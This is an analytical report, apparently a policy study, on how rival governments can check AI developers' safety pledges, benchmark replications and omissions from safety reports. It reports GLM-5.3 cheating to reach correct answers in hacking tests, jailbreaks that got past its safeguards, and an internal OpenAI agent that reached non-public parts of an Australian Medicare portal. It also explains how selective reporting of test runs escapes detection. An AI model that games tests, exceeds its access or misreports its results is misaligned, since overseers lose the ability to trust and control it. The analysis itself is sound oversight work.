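None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, but only Z.ai had promised to. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the AIIA commitments, which don't call for one, so they broke no promise by not publishing, though foreign readers are just as uninformed. Mistral made the same promise as Z.ai and was also more than a year late.

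The index leaves out the other two Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge, MiniMax and 01.AI, so it doesn't show whether they have kept it.

The five American companies published frameworks, but a framework can still fall short of the Seoul text, in which signatories promised to set thresholds and act on them. The panel found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which internal body can halt a release without the agreement of senior executives.

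Few of the thresholds are numerical, and those that are describe amounts of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, in a document it wrote to comply with regulations, gives examples of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. These figures don't specify which test result would show that a model could cause such harm, so an outsider who knew every test score still could not work out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

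The grades for risk assessment are a more direct measure of whether companies test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document their evaluations and use outside testers. They also test versions of their models without the usual training to refuse, which gives a better picture of what the models can do. But none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether access to its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Reviewers found little to assess at the three Chinese companies or Mistral. The graders relied mostly on public documents, so an F may mean that a company tested little or that it published little, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell which.

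The overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its pledges, because it also depends on matters such as military work, user privacy and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Small changes in the grade mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, below the cut-off of 2.3. Two experts had also left the panel and one had joined. The institute still gives OpenAI a C+ at one point in the July text.

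The index also cannot show whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. In November 2025, for example, it rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented" on its sheet for the Seoul commitments, which was xAI's own answer to the survey. By July 2026, xAI had stopped answering the survey and the institute had lowered the rating to "in progress", although the framework had not changed since August 2025.

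Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, but the institute's sheet lists the work as "in progress". In the same survey, the company disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and before the release, and had not mentioned them in the summary on the model card. The changes may well have been harmless, but someone who read only the card would have assumed that the results were for the exact model released.

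### Whether Z.ai had published a framework

In its November 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Z.ai had published a framework and was still putting it into practice. But in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), released that December, the institute wrote that Z.ai, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, had no published framework. The 2026 index also contradicts the November sheet.

The explanation is probably in the survey printed at the back of the December edition. The institute asked companies to pick one of four descriptions of their framework, and Z.ai picked "Published & Implementation in progress", which is almost the same wording as the entry on the sheet. The sheet lists the survey as the source for Anthropic and xAI but lists no source for Z.ai, though the institute seems to have copied that company's answer too. When the institute's staff compiled the evidence on frameworks, they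 looked for Z.ai's framework and did not find it.

It is less clear why Z.ai gave that answer. It may have wanted credit for something it had not done. But the survey also made any company with an unpublished internal framework choose between saying that it had no official published framework and saying that it had published one. Z.ai may have been such a company. It also told the institute that a written policy required it to notify a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which implies that it had some internal rules. The institute could have avoided the confusion by asking for a link to the framework.

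In the survey for the 2026 index, Z.ai chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". This answer deserves more weight than the earlier one because Z.ai gains nothing by admitting it is late. It also matches what the institute's staff found when they searched.

Whether a public document exists is about the easiest fact for a foreign official to check. Yet an official who relied on the November sheet would have recorded Z.ai as compliant, and one who read the whole December index would have found both answers. Only the company's admission settled the question. If Z.ai claimed to have run a particular virus test before releasing a model, there might be no document to search for, and the official would have only the company's answer.

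Other answers from Z.ai also changed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised it as the only company that let outside testers publish their results without censorship. In the 2026 survey Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent tests before release, and its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F. The company may have stopped using outside testers, or it may have read the question differently, since the institute had revised this part of the survey to ask more closely about testers' independence. Z.ai also reported 20 to 30 technical safety staff in one survey and "10+" in the next, which could reflect a cut, a reorganisation or a different way of counting. A foreign reader would have to ask Z.ai again to find out which explanations are right.

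### The Chinese commitments

The AIIA commitments are harder to check from abroad, because a signatory could keep them and send CAICT everything it asks for while leaving little evidence that a foreign reader could find.

The Future of Life Institute collected some evidence on how three signatories have kept the Chinese pledge, though it did not set out to score the pledge itself. Z.ai described a "Safety Center" that works on filters and on stopping users from getting around a model's refusals. It also said it had rehearsed its emergency response and tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The institute found that Alibaba's security team and the team that builds its Qwen models both do safety work. Reviewers also thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

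If these accounts are true, both companies are doing at least part of what they promised in the AIIA commitments. Z.ai may be keeping the Chinese pledge, which a safety team satisfies, while breaking the Seoul one, which requires a published framework. But Z.ai's account is self-reported, and it became public because a foreign non-profit sent a questionnaire.

DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire. The institute found no governance structure and recommends that DeepSeek publish one. On that evidence, DeepSeek has not kept its promise to disclose its governance measures. The evidence that it broke its pledge on testing is weaker, because it may have run tests without publishing them, as the South China Morning Post's source claimed. Chinese officials, unlike American ones, could perhaps find out by asking CAICT.

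Z.ai, a Chinese company, has made a firmer promise than the American company OpenAI about reporting high-risk models to an outside authority. The institute asked companies whether a written policy requires them to report a model that is too risky to release under their own rules. In 2025 Z.ai said that its policy requires it to tell a regulator promptly. OpenAI said in both years that it had no such policy. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed its stronger safeguards, while Google said only that it would "aim to" share information about a model that posed a serious risk to the public.

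This matters less in practice because OpenAI gives government testers early access to some models. It shared GPT-5.5 early with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, and with its British counterpart. US officials may therefore discover a dangerous ability themselves. But neither Z.ai's policy nor OpenAI's practice informs the rival government, which would learn of the danger only if the company or its home government chose to announce it.

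### Promises to pause

The Seoul commitments require a company to stop if it cannot bring a model's risk below its threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned the matching promises in their own frameworks.

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause unilaterally if its models came too close to its danger limits. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, it promises only to consider a pause, and even that promise depends on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also leaves room to adjust safety requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated too.

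When companies explain why they have not kept a pledge, they cite competition, and the argument is a serious one. If one developer stops while its rivals carry on, less careful companies will build the dangerous models anyway. The developer that stopped may also lose money and influence it could have used to make the technology safer. The argument is strongest when a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, because another then adds little risk.

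But a leading developer can nearly always point to a competitor, and under these policies it decides for itself whether that competitor is being careful enough. If every company reasons this way, none ever has to stop. One of the institute's reviewers similarly complained that each developer excuses itself from strict rules when the others do not follow them.

The new wording is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for competition. A company that kept developing a model above its own threshold because its rivals were doing the same would break the pledge. It could avoid an open breach by raising the threshold first, which the pledge does not prevent. None of this shows that any company has continued past a threshold. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a company may stop a model even when its written promise allows it to continue.

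Anthropic's new policy does require more disclosure. The company must now publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model, explaining how it decided to continue development. The policy also provides for outside review of these reports. Perhaps for this reason, the panel's grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A Chinese official reading the policy can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning but has less assurance about what the company will do, and has also seen that Anthropic can rewrite that assurance whenever it likes.

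By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all these offers depend on other well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and none said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

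Under such an offer, a company's duty to stop depends on what it can find out about its rivals. If Anthropic cannot tell whether Z.ai has stopped training a model, it can say the condition has not been met and keep training, and Z.ai can say the same about Anthropic.

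## Honesty: repeating the reported tests

A test score is easier to check than a promise to pause, because anyone who has the model can run the test again. If a company reports that its model answered 91% of a set of science questions correctly, a rival government can ask the model the same questions and see whether it gets about 91%. Researchers call this replication, and it is the most direct check a rival has on whether a company reported the results it obtained.

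### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The clearest example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved model. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings. It also chose a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its customers.

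CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, and said it had reproduced both results. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. CAISI measured a score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond. It did not print Z.ai's figures beside its own or say how close the scores had to be to count as a match.

These two matches are only modest evidence of Z.ai's honesty. CAISI repeated the tests to make sure that its own setup worked and that the compression had not harmed the model. If the scores had differed, its staff would presumably have looked for their own mistake first, and might have adjusted the settings until the scores matched. Z.ai must also have expected others to rerun such popular tests. A dishonest company would report those scores correctly and lie about ones that are harder to repeat. An official can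 therefore be fairly confident that Z.ai did not invent these two scores, but should be only slightly more confident in its other scores than before.

CAISI did dispute Z.ai's broader claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8", two Anthropic models, when the models processed similar amounts of text. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even Opus 4.6, an older model, had scored 60% in an evaluation CAISI published in May.

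This does not show that Z.ai lied about a result. Its claim was about "standard coding benchmarks", and PortBench is not one of them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists two coding scores from Z.ai's model card, 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, but CAISI's assessment included neither test. Z.ai could have reported both scores accurately even if the model does worse on an unseen test. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 nearly 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, so its doubts do not rest on the private test alone. Z.ai's comparison with the Opus models was probably too generous to GLM-5.2.

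CAISI had no reported tests to repeat in three areas where Z.ai had published no results: hacking ability, safeguards against misuse, and agent security (how well a model resists hidden instructions in the emails and documents it handles). CAISI ran its own tests and got mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. A foreign government can learn a lot about a model from such tests, but it can't use them to check the developer's honesty when the developer has reported no results to compare.

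### How large a gap should raise suspicion

Two honest runs of the same test rarely produce the same score, because a model generates its words partly at random. The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a test with *n* questions and a proportion *p* of correct answers. With 198 questions and a score of 91.4%, the standard error is √(0.914 × 0.086/198), or about 2 percentage points, which matches CAISI's figure.

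When a rival compares its own run with the company's, both scores are noisy, so the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times that of a single run, or 2.8 points. Statisticians conventionally treat a difference as notable if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, which would happen by chance only about once in 20 comparisons. Here that means a gap of 5.5 points, or 11 questions. If Z.ai had reported 94%, CAISI's 91.4% would have given no reason for suspicion, but a reported 98% would have needed an explanation.

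This formula allows too large a gap between runs because it treats each run as if it used a fresh set of questions, while a replication uses the same ones. Suppose the model always gets 170 of the 198 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has about a 60% chance on each of the other 18. Its average score is still about 91%, but only those 18 questions vary between runs, so a gap of 3 points would be notable. A company that wants foreign readers to believe its score could publish the model's answer to every question. Readers could then see which answers had changed, which would make small discrepancies much easier to interpret.

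A rival that checks many results should also expect some false alarms. If it repeats 20 honestly reported tests and uses the one-in-20 standard, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look suspicious. It could require a larger gap, about 8.5 points on a test like GPQA-Diamond, or rerun the suspicious test. Rerunning is usually better with an open-weight model, because a fluke, unlike a real exaggeration, probably won't show up again.

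Repeating a test will often fail to expose small lies. Under the 5.5-point standard, a company that added 3 points to its GPQA-Diamond score would be caught only about one time in five. This matters little for safety unless the score is close to a danger threshold. In the earlier virus test example, a dishonest company reported that its model answered 31 of 100 questions correctly, when it had actually answered 64. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is less than 7 points, so a rival that repeated the test in the same way would easily notice the 33-point gap.

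### Innocent reasons for a different score

The arithmetic above holds only if both parties ran the test in the same way, which is hard to arrange. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. A checker who did not know about it might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the limit on how much text the model may process.

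Japan's AI Safety Institute tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on ExploitBench. This test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. When Z.ai launched the model in August, it reported a score of 54.4%. Baptista and Chen noted in Reuters that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures. The institute's first run gave 3.8%.

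According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the institute was suspicious because GLM-5.3 had scored below its predecessor. Its staff read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its work to the grading tool. They changed three settings that determined whether the model could see its earlier reasoning and whether it was told to reason at length. The score rose to 52.1%, close to Z.ai's figure. The institute could not say which change had raised the score.

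| Tester | GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | None reported at release | 54.4% |
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% (best of three attempts per task) |
| UK AISI and CAISI, joint test | 24% | Not tested |

The joint figure in the table comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI therefore published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same test within about a week. Nobody would call this dishonest, and a foreign official who finds a similar gap in a company's results should be equally slow to suspect dishonesty.

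The Japanese run is the better evidence about Z.ai because the institute belongs to another government, Z.ai's score was for a dangerous ability, and the two results nearly match. But the results do not show how the model got its answers. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability, the model cheated to reach some of its correct answers, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Japanese institute also warned that the model might have seen published attacks on the flaws used in its test during training. If so, the model could do much worse against an unfamiliar flaw, even if Z.ai reported its score honestly and others can repeat it.

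Setup mistakes usually make a model look weaker. If a rival gets a lower score than the company reported, the rival may have run the test badly, as the Japanese institute did at first. A higher score is harder to dismiss, because a model is very unlikely to build 20 working attacks by accident. This helps outsiders check safety claims, since a company that wants its model to look harmless will be tempted to report scores that are too low. But a higher score does not prove that the company lied, because the company may have tested the model badly. To show dishonesty, the rival has to repeat the company's own procedure and get a clearly different result, so it needs to know the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. If a company publishes these only after someone challenges its score, it can always blame the difference on the settings.

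### How many results to check

A large safety report may contain dozens of results. Repeating all of them would be expensive, so a rival can check a random sample instead. The Japanese institute put the cost of running GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench at $679 in usage fees, a trivial sum for a government, but other tests need specialist laboratories or weeks of expert time.

Suppose a report contains 20 results, of which 2 are false, and the rival checks 5. The rival misses both false results only if both are among the 15 it did not check. The chance of this is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%, so it catches at least one 45% of the time. This rises to 76% if it checks 10 results and 95% if it checks 15. If only one result were false, 5 checks would catch it 25% of the time. If 5 were false, 5 checks would catch at least one 81% of the time.

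These figures assume that a check always exposes a false result. If a check exposes one only half the time, because the lie is small or the test settings are uncertain, 5 checks catch at least one of the 2 false results just 24% of the time, and 10 checks do so 44% of the time. It can therefore be more useful to replicate a few results carefully than to rush through many.

The rival must also be able to choose any result in the report, without the company knowing the choice in advance. CAISI's two checks on GLM-5.2 do not meet this standard, because CAISI chose familiar public tests that suited its purpose and that a company could have predicted. A random sample works only if the results that are hardest to repeat, such as those that use secret questions about pathogens, are as likely to be chosen as the easiest.

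Even a modest chance of exposure can discourage lying. The pledges carry no penalty for a false report, but exposure by a rival can be costly. At a 45% chance of exposure, a company can expect to lose money by lying if exposure would cost it more than about 2.2 times what it gains from the false results. Exposure might well cost that much for a company that sells to cautious foreign businesses, but it would cost less if customers at home dismissed the accusation as propaganda.

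### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutes test American models too. The July 2025 study by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI included closed American models and found that no model had crossed the study's red lines in any area. Some had crossed its early warning indicators, most often for persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab published an updated edition in February 2026 with newer models and harder hacking scenarios.

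These studies give Chinese officials their own information about American models, but they do little to check what American companies report. The researchers designed their own tests and did not try to reproduce the results in OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards. Often they could not have done so, because American developers keep some of their most sensitive questions secret and run some tests on versions of their models without the usual training to refuse. If a Chinese institute asked the public version the same questions, the model might refuse to answer, and the institute could not tell from the refusal whether the original score was honest.

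CAISI has much better access to both countries' models. It can download the leading Chinese ones. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used the American models through their developers' cloud services, but it ran the ability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Ordinary customers cannot remove these filters.

| Tester and model | How the tester runs it | Safeguards during ability tests |
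|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Chinese open-weight model | On its own servers | Only those trained into the model |
| CAISI, American closed model | Through the developer's service | Outer filters off, trained refusals still on |
| Chinese institute, Chinese open-weight model | On its own servers | Only those trained into the model |
| Chinese institute, American closed model | Through a public service, if it can get access | All on |

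Running a model through its developer's service has other drawbacks for a tester who distrusts the developer. The developer can see the questions, change the model between runs, close the account, and in principle could send an account it recognises to a different model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese institute may already rely on an intermediary. An American company could dismiss any embarrassing result by saying that the institute had not tested the real product.

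Governments can also cut off access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article on GLM-5.2, reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. While the restriction applied, a Chinese institute had no lawful way to repeat Anthropic's tests of either model. The US government may have had good reasons to keep a model with strong hacking skills away from foreigners. The more dangerous a model is, the stronger the case for refusing access, but also the more a rival wants to check the report on it.

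CAISI faced a milder version of this problem with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it between those dates, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than for other models. Publishing weights is a commercial decision that Chinese companies could reverse. If they did, American officials would have this difficulty checking Chinese reports much more often.

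Because of this difference in access, an American official can for now often test a Chinese company's claim, while a Chinese official usually has to trust an American company's. This doesn't show which country's companies are more honest. Z.ai deserves some credit for exposing its scores to checks that could have embarrassed it, though it also had commercial reasons to publish the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their safety tests than Z.ai does, but a Chinese reader can confirm less of it.

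### When the tester is also an interested party

A Chinese official might reasonably doubt CAISI, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that CAISI produced it under President Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, said that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Adoption has no bearing on whether a model is safe, and including it made the evaluation look more like a comparison of national industries than a safety test.

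The argument grew sharper in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady.

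CAISI's figures suggest that neither party needed to lie to reach such different conclusions. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. On all three mathematics tests, V4 did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek had claimed to match. V4 fell behind mainly on three tests that DeepSeek had not included in its report: 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles, 44% against 60% on PortBench, and 32% against 46% on hacking challenges.

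To convert such scores into a lag in months, CAISI used a statistical method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI then compared V4's estimated ability with that of earlier American models. It weighted five subject areas equally, so abstract reasoning, with one listed test, counted as much as mathematics, with three. That choice is defensible, but a different weighting would have produced a different lag.

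In its defence, CAISI says that it committed to its set of tests beforehand and did not choose them based on the results. If so, it did not search for tests that DeepSeek would fail, but it could still have designed a set that it expected to favour American models, even if that was not its aim. A sceptic also has to take the commitment on trust unless CAISI publishes a dated list of tests before it runs them.

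Some of CAISI's findings are favourable to Chinese models, which is some evidence of its honesty. It found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. UK AISI also ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. Britain is an American ally, so a Chinese official may not consider these tests fully independent, but they make it less likely that CAISI simply invented its result.

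The same problem arises when companies test one another's models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in both results. Anyone, including Z.ai, can download GLM-5.3 and check the first result if they know which techniques Anthropic used, but they need access to Anthropic's service to check the second.

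Chinese researchers who doubt CAISI's results can likewise run GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond or SWE-Bench Verified themselves, and they could show it if CAISI had misreported those scores. They cannot do this with PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. CAISI has a good reason for this, because developers could train their models on a public test, and a high score would then mean little. But it means that only CAISI can check the strongest evidence against Z.ai's claim about the Opus models. CAISI could publish PortBench once it has a replacement, and Z.ai could then run the old test on the same weights that CAISI downloaded.

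## Completeness: what a true report can leave out

When a rival repeats every test in a company's report and gets the same scores, it has good evidence that the company was honest about those tests. It learns nothing about tests the company left out, because it is repeating only those the company chose to publish. A random check of the report may find a false result, but it can't find an omitted one.

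Omissions can also make a published result misleading without replication exposing the problem. Suppose again that a company considers a model too dangerous to release if it answers more than 50 out of 100 virus questions correctly, and that this model's true average is 52. The company runs the test ten times, using 100 new questions each time. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lowest of the ten will typically be about 44. If the company publishes only that run, the score it reports is real. A rival that runs the test once will probably get a score near 52. The gap of 8 points is well short of the 14 that would justify suspicion, so the rival has no grounds for accusing the company. Yet the nine missing runs would have shown that the model was probably over the limit.

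To prove an omission, an official has to show that the missing test, model or incident exists and that the company should have reported it. The second point can be as hard to prove as the first, because neither pledge names a required test.

### How many Chinese releases had published results

The SemiAnalysis study, published in October 2026, is the largest count of missing reports. The firm looked for published safety results for each of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The table's figures come from the Reuters account in The Indian Express.

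| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the named model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for the named model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a qualifying result nor a complete lack of disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, explains which releases the researchers counted. They searched model cards, release notes and technical reports, and counted a release if they found a score or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, ways around the safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document on its training methods that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but does not tie a result to a particular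 model. Neither news report explains the 13 releases in the last row. They probably came with general statements like this, or with results that the researchers could not match to one model.

A release counts under the rule even if its only published result is a privacy score, so fewer than 31 releases may have had published results for dangerous capabilities.

The study treats model variants strictly and does not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, the study counts one release with a result and seven without. This is defensible, because a smaller or retrained version can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage for developers that release many small models. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies' safety by their percentages, because the companies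 name and divide their versions differently. Still, small variants are unlikely to explain most of the gap. If each of the 31 results also covered four related models, 155 releases would have results, or 18%. Each result would have to cover about 14 releases for the share to reach half.

The 3.6% figure is also a poor measure of whether companies kept the Chinese pledge. The pledge dates from December 2024, so the study includes almost four years of releases that predate it. The study also includes 116 research models and 741 meant for products. A separate figure for product releases since the start of 2025 would be more useful.

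SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, which suggests that their rate is higher. But Google and Meta have also released many small open-weight models, and counting each of these separately might make the American rate lower than Americans expect. Nobody can say how large the difference is until someone counts releases in both countries by the same rule.

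### Tests that exist without a published result

SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may have run tests privately, and there is good evidence that Chinese developers' models go through some tests that foreigners never see. CAICT publishes results from its safety benchmark every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested nine models that handle images as well as text, including one from DeepSeek, and seven language models, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. But CAICT does not disclose publicly which company got which score.

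Chinese developers also have to file their public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that filing costs a small company tens of thousands of yuan and takes months of review, and that many local governments now require a successful filing before they offer support. Large developers can easily afford to file.

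These private tests probably provide little evidence about catastrophic risks, however. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations at China's main AI conference in July 2026, found that the authorities still concentrate on information security and the content models produce. It also found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance rather than a research priority. If so, a laboratory that satisfies the regulator has little reason to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. An American official who finds no published results for a large Chinese developer should therefore assume that the developer has tested its models' content, but not that it has tested them for dangerous capabilities.

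### Releases with no report, or a late one

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that urges China to make such testing compulsory. DeepSeek may still have tested the model privately.

OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. That description may have been fair, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models needed a report. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions would have counted as three releases with no result at launch.

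Other American reports of that period came late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had said that it considered the first version experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August, about six weeks later. A group of British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing test results. Google's defence was weaker on the substance, because people were already using the model when the card appeared.

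Chinese reports have come even later. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published its detailed safety results that September in a paper in *Nature*. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 Chinese releases, 22 of which had none at launch.

A late report matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If Google's card had revealed a serious danger in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could have withdrawn the model. By the time DeepSeek published its results for R1, people around the world had copies that it could not recall.

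Practice among the leading American companies seems to have improved since then. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations than its competitors. But the institute graded companies as a whole and did not check every release, so a company could get a good grade even if it had published no report for several small models.

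### Gaps inside a published report

A developer can publish a report that leaves out a whole area of risk. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests that covered hacking, biology and loss of human control. For example, Z.ai published nothing on GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse, and foreigners learned about them only because CAISI ran its own tests. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2026, lists models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities among the risks. According to SemiAnalysis, however, the framework places no binding duties on developers based on what their models can do, so it does not require them to publish tests for these risks.

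Public test results can also cover less over time. Ding noted in ChinAI that CAICT's quarterly updates had shrunk in scope since the first, fairly comprehensive version of its benchmark. A foreign ministry would need to keep earlier editions and compare them with the latest results to notice what had been dropped.

American reports have gaps of this kind too. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic because its latest round of risk assessment included no trial of whether its model helped people do harm. Such trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for not running one. The institute could notice the gap only because Anthropic's reports were detailed enough to show which tests it had run, and the gap would be harder to see in a two-page model card.

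A report can also describe a different version of a model from the one people use. Google disclosed its late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro only in response to a survey. Open-weight developers often publish a family of models, each adapted for a particular use, and a variant built for writing software may be much better at hacking than the model the company tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November 2026, may be Kimi K3 with further training. A safety test of K3 would still be some evidence about K3.1-Pro, but weaker evidence if the extra training had improved the skills the test measures.

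Companies also use models that they have not released. These models may have no public report, because a system card normally accompanies a release, even though staff may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports at regular intervals, whether or not it releases a model, partly addresses this. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey had three questions on internal use, compared with six on outside testing before release. Internal models may matter more to a rival government than public ones, because a company's most capable system is often one it has not yet released.

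The clearest example is an OpenAI model, unreleased at the time, that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. A foreign official could have read every system card OpenAI had published by then without learning that the model existed.

### How three companies' incidents came to light

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a question about public healthcare costs reached non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies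 to its public products.

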